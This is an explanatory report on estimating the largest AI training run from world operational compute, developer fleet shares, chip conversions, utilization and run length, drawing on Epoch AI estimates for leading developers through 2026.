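# From total AI computing capacity to the size of the largest training run

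## From total capacity to one training run: the units and the formula

Training a large AI model takes many thousands of specialized chips, which work together for weeks or months to adjust the numbers inside the model (its parameters) until it predicts its data well. This process is called a training run, and its size is the total arithmetic the chips perform. Forecasters of AI progress want to know how large the biggest run will be because models trained with more arithmetic have generally been more capable. Developers publish little about their largest runs, so forecasters often start by estimating how many chips and data centers the world will have, then work out how much of that capacity one run could use.

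The simplest inference assumes that the largest training run uses a fixed fraction of the world's AI capacity, so if total capacity triples in a year, the capacity used by the largest run triples too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI computing, made an inference of this kind in its 2024 forecast of scaling through 2030. Its best guess was that the company with the largest share would hold about 33% of AI data-center capacity, and that perhaps 80% of that company's capacity could go to training when a large run begins. Multiplying the two guesses gives about 26% of total capacity for a single run.

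But both percentages can change over time, and small differences in yearly growth compound. If the largest run grows threefold a year, it will be 81 times larger after four years, but if it grows fivefold a year, it will be 625 times larger. A forecaster who predicts capabilities from run size would expect very different models in the two cases. Run size also matters to regulators, because the European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the largest run first and uses it to derive the number of models above a given size, so an error in the largest run also leads to an error in the number of regulated models.

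### What the units measure

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second, just as distance is measured in miles and speed in miles per hour.

For many language models the amount follows from the design. When the model reads one token (a word or a piece of one), each parameter costs about 2 FLOP, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter costs about twice as much again. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the group fills in its database of models, therefore gives the rule of thumb 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 100 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. (In designs that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.)

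Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which expresses capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. A chip two and a half times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5 H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, or roughly 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>.

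That peak applies to 8-bit arithmetic, in which the chip stores each number in eight binary digits. At 16 bits the numbers are more precise, but the H100 runs at half the speed. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, rates an H100 at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second because the forecast uses 16-bit arithmetic. Using the 8-bit speed for a run that trains at 16 bits would double the estimate of its size. H100e also describes training better than it describes inference, which is running a trained model to answer users or do work inside the company. In inference, the speed of a chip's memory often matters more than the speed of its arithmetic, and Dean uses a memory-based unit for it.

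Companies tend to announce data centers in gigawatts, so another conversion is needed. IT power is the peak electricity draw of the computing equipment. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. An H100 alone is rated at 700 watts. With its share of the server and surrounding equipment, it needs about 1,450 watts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's 2026 figures. The group's 2024 forecast allowed 1,700 watts with cooling included. Companies do not always say which kind of power they mean. When OpenAI disclosed its capacity in gigawatts, Epoch AI estimated a 90% chance that it meant IT power.

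The number of H100e in a gigawatt also depends on the generation of chip. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts of IT power and counts as 2.53 H100e. A gigawatt of IT power therefore runs about 690,000 H100e if the chips are H100s, and about 1.2 million if they are GB200s. While developers are installing newer chips, growth in gigawatts understates growth in H100e.

No training run reaches its chips' peak speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Model FLOP utilization (MFU, or just utilization) is the useful training arithmetic a system completes, divided by what its chips could do at peak in the same time. "Useful" excludes calculations that the system repeats only to save memory. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as the typical range for large runs. Hardware failures also waste time, and engineers call the fraction of running time spent on useful training work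 "goodput". In the formula below, utilization is an average over the whole run, including stoppages.

### The formula

A developer's fleet is all the operational compute it can use at a given time, whether it owns the chips or rents them. "Operational" means installed and running in a data center, so chips that a manufacturer has sold but nobody has switched on do not count, and neither does capacity that exists only in an announcement. The fleet does several jobs at once. Part of it serves customers, part runs experiments or generates training data, and part may be training the next model. The size of that model's run is:

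**run size = world operational compute × developer share × concurrent share × peak speed per H100e × utilization × run length**

Invented round numbers show how it works.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| World operational compute | All AI chips installed and running | 10 million H100e |
| Developer share | The developer's fleet divided by the world total | 10% |
| Concurrent share | Fraction of the fleet the run occupies while under way | 40% |
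| Peak speed per H100e | At 8-bit precision | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second |
| Utilization | Useful arithmetic as a fraction of peak | 40% |
| Run length | Time from start to finish | 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds |

The developer has 1 million H100e and uses 400,000 of them for the run. At 40% of peak, they deliver 3.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> useful FLOP each second, or about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP over 90 days. That is more than 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

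The second half of the formula is standard accounting. In its guidelines for developers who must report under the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) multiplies the number of chips by the duration, the peak speed and the utilization. The first three terms above show where the number of chips comes from. If that number changes during the run, the Commission calculates each period separately and adds the results. Likewise, the two shares and the world total have to describe the months in which the run takes place, rather than the model's release date. If world capacity triples every year, capacity six months ago was only 58% of what it is today, so a forecaster who uses today's capacity for a new model will overestimate the number of chips used to train it.

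The multiplication also leaves out the physical connections between chips. Chips that train one model together must repeatedly combine their results, and they sit idle if the connection between them is slow. (Inference depends less on fast links, since sites a thousand miles apart can serve different users.) The chips in a run must therefore fit on a single campus, meaning one data-center site whose buildings share a local network and power supply, or on several sites with links good enough for joint training.

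Suppose the developer's million H100e sit on five campuses of 200,000 each. The run in the table needs 400,000, more than any one campus has. The developer can connect two campuses or do a run half the size. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes connecting campuses as a way for companies to get past the limits on how much power a single location can supply.

### From sizes to growth rates

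Because the terms multiply, so do their growth factors, where a factor of 3 means that something triples in a year and a factor of 1 means that it stays put:

**growth of the run = growth of world compute × growth of developer share × growth of concurrent share × growth of speed per H100e × growth of utilization × growth of run length**

Percentage growth rates are easy to combine incorrectly. If world compute grows by 200% and the developer's share of it grows by 50%, the developer's fleet becomes 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 times as large. That is growth of 350%, not the 250% obtained by adding the two percentages. Speed per H100e is fixed by definition, so its growth factor is 1 unless the run switches to a different numerical precision. A world total measured in H100e already includes the gains from faster chips, so a separate term for better chips would count those gains twice.

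Epoch AI has checked this kind of multiplication against past models. It fitted separate trends to the chip speed, number of chips and training time of leading models. For the models where it knew all three, their product grew at nearly the same rate as the size of the training runs.

When world compute triples, the largest run also triples if the other factors in the formula don't change or their changes cancel out. If the developer in the table also raises its share of world compute from 10% to 15% and trains for four months instead of three, its run grows by a factor of 3 × 1.5 × 1.33, or about 6. With the same tripling of world compute, if its share and run length stay the same but growing demand from customers and experiments cuts the concurrent share from 40% to 20%, the run grows by a factor of only 1.5.

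In Dean's forecast, the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it grows 1.5-fold a year, so the company's own compute grows about 3.4-fold a year. But the fraction of that compute used for training runs, which holds steady at around 40% through 2026, falls to 20% by the end of 2027 as experiments and data generation use more of it.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that the computing power used for the largest runs can grow faster than the world's total only by taking a larger share of it, which cannot continue indefinitely. The run in the example uses 4% of world compute (40% of 10%), so raising the two shares could contribute at most a factor of 25, and that would require one developer to own every AI chip on Earth and use them all for one run. A developer whose fleet quadruples each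 year while the world's triples would go from 10% of the total to all of it in eight years. The limit on run length is less strict, but extending a 90-day run to a full year gives only a one-time factor of about four.

The physical condition can override the shares. If the run already fills the developer's largest campus, and the developer cannot train across sites, the run can grow only as fast as that campus does. The campus's capacity might double while the developer's fleet triples, because much of the new equipment goes to other sites. The run would then double, if utilization and run length stayed the same.

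### Concurrent share and budget share

The concurrent share is probably the easiest term to get wrong, because people often describe the budget share in the same words. "The run used 40% of the company's compute" might mean that the run occupied 40% of the chips while it was under way, which is the concurrent share, or that it consumed 40% of everything the company's chips could do that year, which is the budget share. The budget share is the natural one to take from annual accounts, which report spending by the year.

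If the fleet stays constant, a run's share of the year's compute is its share of the chips multiplied by the fraction of the year it lasts. A run that takes 40% of the chips for three months therefore uses 10% of the year's compute. The run in the table used 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Entering 10% in the formula as the concurrent share, with a length of three months, would give about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Applying 40% to the whole year's compute would give 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. These two estimates differ by a factor of 16, even though both start from correct percentages for the same run.

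Fleets are not constant, and growth makes the conversion depend on timing:

**budget share = concurrent share × run length in years × (average fleet during the run ÷ average fleet over the year)**

Imagine a fleet that adds 100,000 H100e every quarter.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Budget share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet (H100e) | 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | |
| Run on 40% of the fleet, Q1 only | 40,000 | | | | 4% |
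| Run on 40% of the fleet, Q4 only | | | | 160,000 | 16% |
| Run on a fixed 80,000 H100e for nine months | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | | 24% |

The two three-month runs have the same concurrent share and the same length, but the later one is four times as large and uses four times as much of the year's compute. The nine-month run starts on 80% of the fleet but uses less than a quarter of the year's compute. Because the fleet grows, the same chips are only 27% of it by the run's last quarter, and the run's concurrent share averages 40%.

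The 80% in Epoch AI's forecast describes a company's capacity at the moment a large run starts, and it depends on growth in training compute. Suppose that serving last year's models takes as much compute as training them did, and that training compute grows fourfold a year. Then four units go to training new models for every unit that goes to inference, and training gets 80% of the total. Dean's 40% is an average over a longer period, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to. Neither figure is quite the share of capacity that a single run uses at one time. Epoch AI's 80% covers all compute not used for inference, and if a quarter of that went to experiments and smaller models, the largest run would start with 60% of the company's capacity.

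## How much AI compute exists and how fast it grows

Nobody publishes a count of the AI chips running in the world's data centers, so estimates of the formula's first term, world operational compute, start from sales. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The number of individual chips shipped was also about 20 million, because millions of older or cheaper chips that count for well under one H100e each happened to offset newer chips that count for more than two.

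The total covers dedicated AI chips from the largest designers, chiefly Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out smaller lines, such as Microsoft's and Meta's in-house chips, and doesn't subtract retired chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* treats counting retired chips as a minor error because sales have grown so fast. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at year's end.

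Chips that have been bought but not yet switched on require a larger correction. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a server manufacturer, before the data center receives them. If chips start running one quarter after their sale, operational compute at the end of 2025 equaled everything sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. With a two-quarter lag, it was about 12 million. Epoch AI later modeled the lag as half a quarter to two quarters, with a middle value of one, so 16 million is the better single estimate and 12 million is near the low end.

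### From dollars and gigawatts to H100e

Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the total and reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* splits this revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. For the third quarter of 2025, it attributes about $23 billion to the B300, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At $43,000 each, that is about 540,000 chips. Each counts as 2.53 H100e, which gives 1.37 million H100e.

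Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on the method. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.5 million Blackwells. In H100e, the model's total is only about 7% lower than Huang's, because its higher Hopper count partly offsets its lower Blackwell count.

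Evidence on the other designers is weaker. For Google's chips, Epoch AI works from the revenue of Broadcom, which helps design them and arranges their manufacture. For Amazon's Trainium2, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates a total of 2.5 million chips, with a range of 2 to 3 million, assuming that two large campuses with about 1.3 million chips held roughly half of them. A Trainium2 counts as only about two-thirds of an H100e, so an error of half a million chips changes the world total by less than 2%. For Huawei, even the speed of the chips is uncertain, since published figures for one of its main chips range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second at 16 bits.

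Forecasters can also estimate H100e from gigawatts of IT power if they can estimate the mix of chips it runs. Epoch AI estimates that a typical Nvidia mix at the end of 2025 was about three Hoppers for every two Blackwells. A fleet with that mix provides about 945,000 H100e per gigawatt. At that rate, the 16 million operational H100e would need about 17 gigawatts.

The conversion from gigawatts to H100e is less reliable for a single announcement. A gigawatt might provide 1.2 million H100e at an all-GB200 site. It provides only about 580,000 if the chips are Trainium2s and the gigawatt is facility power, almost a quarter of which goes to cooling and losses.

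### The total in late 2026

Epoch AI's sales estimates for 2026 are still incomplete, so the 2026 figures here are rough extrapolations from its growth trend. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's sales in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the market, so all designers together sold about 4.5 million. If quarterly sales followed the trend, they rose to about 9 million in the third quarter of 2026 and will reach about 11 million in the fourth.

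| H100e | End of 2025 | End of 2026, extrapolated | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | 20 million | 53 million | 2.6 |
| Operational, one-quarter lag | 16 million | 42 million | 2.6 |
| Operational, two-quarter lag | 12 million | 33 million | 2.7 |

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, the same rate as in the table. Both numbers come from the same sales data, so their agreement mostly confirms the arithmetic.

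Nvidia's accounts provide a more independent check. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4* reports data-center revenue of $75.2 billion for the quarter that ended in April 2026. If four-fifths of that came from computing hardware, as in earlier years, and the typical chip still cost $43,000, Nvidia sold about 3.5 million H100e. At an unchanged market share, the world total for that quarter would be about 5.4 million, somewhat below the trend of roughly 6 million. Epoch AI also sees signs of slower growth, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Broadcom's shipments of Google chips, however, doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100e. A total of around 40 million operational H100e at the end of 2026 seems reasonable, but it could easily be 25% too high or too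 low.

### Why precision changes the answer

The speed ratios between most chips are about the same in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, because each chip runs about half as fast at 16 bits. The choice of precision matters when a new chip improves more at one precision than at others.

Nvidia's GB300 is the clearest example so far of how the choice of measure affects estimates of computing capacity. It is no faster than the GB200 at 8 bits, so both count as about 2.5 H100e, but it is much faster at 4 bits. In a study of what buyers get for their money, Epoch AI multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so that 4-bit speed also counts. On that measure, a GB300 is worth about 3.8 H100s. By the end of 2025, the GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending on AI chips, enough to affect the growth rate of the world total. The study's figures imply that the capacity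 sold in 2025 was about 3.1 times the capacity sold in 2024, compared with 2.7 times when measured in 8-bit H100e.

The lower number applies to a run that trains at 8 bits, because 4-bit speed doesn't help such a run. Using 4-bit capacity in the first term of the formula and the H100's 8-bit speed in the fourth would overstate the size of the run the chips could perform.

H100e can also understate growth. Epoch AI's index of capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks over many steps) accounts for memory and communication between chips. It rose 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute rose 2.6-fold. This difference affects how many users a fleet can serve, but not the size of a training run.

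### Why compute outgrows power and spending

A GB200 does about 75% more arithmetic per watt than an H100. Denser circuits, better designs and support for lower precision have contributed to such gains. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the improvement for leading chips at roughly 40% a year. Its comparison of a 2020 Nvidia chip with a 2024 one shows a threefold gain, or about 32% a year. A third is a fair round number for the annual gain. It is consistent with figures from OpenAI, the one large developer that has disclosed its power use. OpenAI's gigawatts tripled each year through 2025 while its H100e roughly quadrupled, which works out to about a third more compute per watt each year.

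The amount of compute a dollar buys has also grown, by an average of about 49% a year since 2023. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell. Chips have improved at similar rates per dollar and per watt, so the power needed for each dollar of chips has stayed about flat. Growth in spending therefore roughly tracks growth in the gigawatts that companies add, and compute grows faster than both.

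In 2025 the large cloud companies increased their capital spending by about 70%. Each dollar bought about 1.6 times as much compute as before, so the amount of compute sold that year grew 2.7-fold. The world's total stock of compute tripled. The formula uses the total stock, so the tripling is the relevant growth rate.

### Stock and flow

The stock is all the compute that exists at a given moment, and the flow is what companies add during a year. They are related by:

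**growth of the stock = 1 + (compute added during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)**

By the end of 2024, chip makers had sold about 6.7 million H100e in total. In 2025 they sold another 13.3 million, tripling the total.

Suppose operational compute tripled over the past year, from 5.3 million to 16 million H100e, a gain of 10.7 million. If companies add another 10.7 million the next year, the stock reaches 26.7 million, a growth factor of 1.67. The same addition a year later brings it to 37.3 million, a factor of 1.4. So if a ceiling on construction holds annual additions constant, the stock keeps growing, but by a smaller factor each year.

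If the ceiling is on power, so that companies can add only a fixed number of gigawatts each year, the H100e they add will still grow by about a third annually, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

| Stock in millions of H100e (growth factor) | Same H100e added each year | Same gigawatts added each year | H100e added grow 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| After 1 year | 26.7 (1.67) | 30.2 (1.89) | 42.7 (2.67) |
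| After 2 years | 37.3 (1.40) | 49.2 (1.63) | 109 (2.56) |
| After 3 years | 48.0 (1.29) | 74.5 (1.51) | 276 (2.52) |

In the last column, the stock's growth factor approaches 2.5, the same as the flow's. This happens whenever additions grow at a steady rate for several years, so forecasters can often confuse the two growth rates without much harm. In January 2026, for example, Epoch AI described total computing capacity as growing 3.3-fold a year, although it had fitted that trend to quarterly sales. Confusing them causes larger errors when additions level off. In the first column, the flow has stopped growing, yet the stock triples over the next three years.

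Chip retirements hardly matter while the stock is tripling every year. But if additions stayed at 10.7 million a year and chips lasted five years, the stock would stop growing at about 53 million, because owners would then be scrapping as many chips as they installed. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years.

### Putting a growth rate into the formula

The formula needs the growth factor of operational compute, in H100e at 8 bits, between the dates of the two runs. Forecasts rarely come in that form. Suppose a forecaster expects spending on AI chips to rise by 50% in 2027 and each dollar to buy 40% more compute. Annual sales, measured in H100e, would then grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1. If sales in 2026 are about 33 million H100e, as in the extrapolation above, sales in 2027 would be about 69 million. Adding these to the 53 million sold by the end of 2026 gives a stock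 of 122 million, 2.3 times as large as a year earlier. The formula needs this factor of 2.3, not the 1.5 for spending or the 2.1 for annual sales.

To convert a forecast from gigawatts to H100e, the forecaster likewise multiplies the gigawatts added each year by the H100e per gigawatt of that year's chips, then adds the result to the existing stock. Applying the newest chips' efficiency to every gigawatt in the world would wrongly assume that old data centers had switched to those chips.

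The installation lag affects growth only if it changes. If the lag is constant, operational compute follows the same path as sales, a few months later. But if the industry had shortened its lag from two quarters to one at the end of 2025, operational compute would have risen from 12 to 16 million H100e without any extra sales. A forecaster who mistook that one-time gain of a third for part of the trend would overestimate operational compute in every later year.

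## How much of the world's AI compute one developer can use

At the end of 2025, OpenAI could probably use more AI compute than any other developer. It had access to about 1.74 million of the roughly 16 million H100e then running, a developer share of 11%. That is a third of the 33% that Epoch AI's 2024 forecast assumed for the company with the largest share. Part of the gap comes from the difference between the chips a company owns and the chips an AI developer can use.

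### Owning, renting, using and reassigning

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the chips they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, and by the end of June it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute but rents much of it to other companies, including Anthropic.

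Epoch AI counts the compute that is operational and available to each developer, even if some of it is idle at times. In this report, a developer's fleet means the same thing. Counting chips by owner would suggest that OpenAI could hardly train anything, and it would credit Google with chips that Anthropic uses for Claude.

The size of a developer's largest training run also depends on whether it can reassign chips, for example from answering customers' questions to training a new model. If it cannot reassign a chip that serves customers, that chip adds to its revenue but not to its largest run. The type of chip can also limit reassignment. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Trainium2 chips drew about half the power in Anthropic's fleet and Nvidia and Google chips drew the rest, so a run that needed identical chips could not have used the whole fleet. OpenAI's fleet, almost all Nvidia in 2025,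 is also becoming more mixed. The company has agreed to rent 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026).

### Deciding whose compute it is

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, and Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's GPT models this way. Anthropic pays for the compute behind the Claude sales, books all the revenue and gives the cloud company a cut. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's GPT sales and did not pay for the compute. Since April 2026, it has received no share of that revenue. Epoch AI follows the accounting, so it includes the compute for cloud sales of Claude in Anthropic's fleet but leaves the compute for Microsoft's GPT sales out of OpenAI's.

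Including Microsoft's chips could raise the estimate of OpenAI's fleet by up to about 25%, but OpenAI probably couldn't use them for training, so it makes sense to leave them out here. Anthropic's case is less clear because a developer may not control the chips in a cloud company's service, even if it pays for them. Epoch AI estimates that serving Claude through cloud companies used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Excluding that share would lower the estimate of Anthropic's fleet from 1.19 million H100e to about 1.07 million.

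Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, is harder to separate from its parent. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief has said that around half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. DeepMind's models use some of that half, because businesses buy access to Gemini through Google Cloud. They also use part of the other half, for research, the Gemini app and AI answers in Google Search. Epoch AI's middle guesses are 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

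**0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46% of Google's running compute, or about 1.6 million H100e**

The 35% and 57% are educated guesses. Businesses probably used Gemini less than Claude, and Anthropic's inference for all customers probably took less than 1 million H100e, which limits the first figure. For the second, Epoch AI looks at a budget line, mostly for shared AI research, on which Google's parent company spent almost $17 billion in 2025. That is close to OpenAI's $19 billion of research and development. DeepMind's share of Google's compute could plausibly be from a third to two-thirds. Unlike OpenAI, Google could also move chips from its advertising or search systems to a large training run if it thought the run was worth it.

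Meta also has to divide its computing capacity between its AI lab and its recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. These systems are large AI models that run on the same kinds of chips as a chatbot. They support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year, so Meta has good reason to give them plenty of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, had about half of Meta's 1.7 million running H100e, with a range of 33% to 80%. The evidence for this split is mostly estimates by outside analysts.

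Rental deals can change which developer uses compute without changing its ownership. SpaceX owns two large campuses near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, through its acquisition of the AI developer xAI, now called SpaceXAI. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. This reduced the compute available to SpaceXAI and increased Anthropic's, but left the world total unchanged. By mid-2026 the two campuses had about 1.4 million H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI could still use about 1.1 million of that.

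### Five fleets at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the fleets of five leading American developers. The last column gives each fleet as a share of 16 million H100e, the world's operational compute if chips start running one quarter after their sale.

| Developer | Fleet (million H100e) | 90% interval | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
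| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 | | 38% |

DeepMind may really have been first, since its interval extends well above OpenAI's. The SpaceXAI estimate is the most certain because SpaceX has published chip counts for its campuses. Epoch AI's methodology page gives a slightly higher figure, though, of 0.64 million.

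If the installation lag was two quarters, only about 12 million H100e were running worldwide, and OpenAI's share was closer to 15%. The five developers' combined share rises only to about 47%, because Epoch AI derives the DeepMind and Meta fleets from chips their parent companies own, and a longer lag means that fewer of those were running too. So more than half of the world's AI compute was probably used for other things, such as recommending videos, serving smaller developers or running models that anyone can download.

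### From OpenAI's gigawatts to H100e

OpenAI's published power capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI first adjusts these figures because each could be off by up to 0.05 gigawatts from rounding, and there is a small chance that OpenAI meant facility power rather than IT power. The adjusted middle estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.95 gigawatts of IT power.

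Epoch AI next works out which chips used that power. OpenAI mostly rents chips on contracts of several years, so chips that join its fleet tend to stay. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the power OpenAI added each year went to the chips Nvidia had been selling about three months earlier, in the same proportions. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, 60% of the new power would go to the 1,500-watt chips. Epoch AI then divides the power for each type of chip by its watts per chip to get the number of chips, and converts that number to H100e.

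| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | Fleet (H100e) | H100e added per gigawatt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 384,000 | 700,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 1,050,000 |

A gigawatt of H100s provides about 690,000 H100e, so the 2024 figure in the last column fits a year in which OpenAI mostly added chips of that generation. The 2025 figure lies between the values for H100s and GB200s because OpenAI added both.

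OpenAI's growth in 2024 is less certain than the table suggests, because 0.2 gigawatts is a rounded figure that could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25. From rounding alone, OpenAI's power could have grown by a factor of 2.2 to 4.3 that year. The range for 2025 is much narrower, about 2.8 to 3.5.

Spending gives a second estimate. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. These totals reflect the average fleet over each year, but if spending grew smoothly, it had reached a rate of about $24 billion a year by December 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, found in August 2025 that long contracts cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e per hour. At $1.60, $24 billion rents about 1.7 million H100e for a year.

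Epoch AI's fuller version of this calculation gives 1.64 million, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. Its agreement with the power estimate is reassuring because one calculation starts from power and the other from spending. The agreement also makes it less likely that OpenAI meant facility power, which could put the fleet at just over 1 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 and power gives 384,000.

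The Anthropic estimate has weaker support. It starts from the 1.4 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI attributed to Anthropic in a memo to investors, and a company's figure for its rival may be biased. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute as OpenAI in 2025, though by the memo's figures it had about 74% as much power. Cheaper chips and a late surge in capacity could explain the difference. But two Amazon campuses probably provided Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and it also rented Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere, so its total was likely above 1 million H100e.

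### What changed in 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in testimony that the company's compute bill for 2026 would be $50 billion, about three times as much as in 2025. According to Epoch AI, some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays figures from The Information that put Anthropic at 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028.

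With a total of 5 to 6 gigawatts, OpenAI would have 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e if each gigawatt it added in 2026 provides about 1.2 million, as a gigawatt of GB200s does. That is 13% to 16% of the 42 million H100e extrapolated for the whole world. Anthropic, with 5 gigawatts and a somewhat less efficient mix of chips, would have about 5.2 million, or 12%. The two companies' combined share would then have risen from 18% to 25–28% in one year.

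Anthropic's accounts suggest a smaller fleet, at least until the autumn. Its compute and infrastructure costs were $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $39 billion at an annual rate, compared with $6.8 billion of cloud spending in all of 2025. But *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of the quarter's cost was for short-term compute, which the company said costs "significantly more" than capacity on long contracts.

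Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, starting in October 2026, for about 280,000 H100e at Colossus. That is about $4.50 per H100e per hour, roughly three times the 2025 price for long contracts. If Anthropic paid about the same rate for its short-term compute, $5.0 billion bought only about half a million H100e for the quarter. If the rest of its compute cost $1.00 to $1.50 per H100e per hour, its whole fleet averaged between 2 and 2.7 million H100e.

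That would be 7% to 9% of the world's operational compute at the time, only slightly more than Anthropic's share at the end of 2025. The prices are guesses, so the fleet could be larger. But to reach 5 gigawatts by December, Anthropic would have to roughly double its fleet in a few months. New capacity from SpaceX and Microsoft in the fourth quarter makes that possible. Until there is better evidence, a forecaster should treat the 5-gigawatt figure as a plan.

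### If leaders quadruple while the world triples

Suppose two leading developers together have 20% of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's roughly did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's triples. Their joint share then grows by a factor of 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.33, each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Epoch AI uses this example to show how quickly the leaders could run out of room to increase their share.

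The leaders would also need a growing fraction of the new compute. If the world's total at the start of a year is 1 and the leaders hold a share *s* of it, they add 3*s* during the year while the world adds 2, so they take a fraction 1.5*s* of the new compute.

| Year | Share at start | Fraction of new compute the leaders need | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 27% | 40% | 36% |
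| 3 | 36% | 53% | 47% |
| 4 | 47% | 71% | 63% |
| 5 | 63% | 95% | 84% |
| 6 | 84% | 126% | impossible |

In the fifth year the two developers would need almost every new AI chip in the world, and in the sixth they would need more than all of them. They could take over chips that other companies are using, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1, but by then other companies would have few left.

Eventually, therefore, the leading developers' compute must grow more slowly, or the world's must grow faster, until the two rates match. Once a developer's share of world compute stops rising, its compute grows only as fast as the world's total.

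The world's AI compute could grow faster because the leaders' purchases pay for new data centers and chip factories. But Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, already almost 1% of the world's economic output. Even with better chips, that spending would have to more than double each year to keep compute growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

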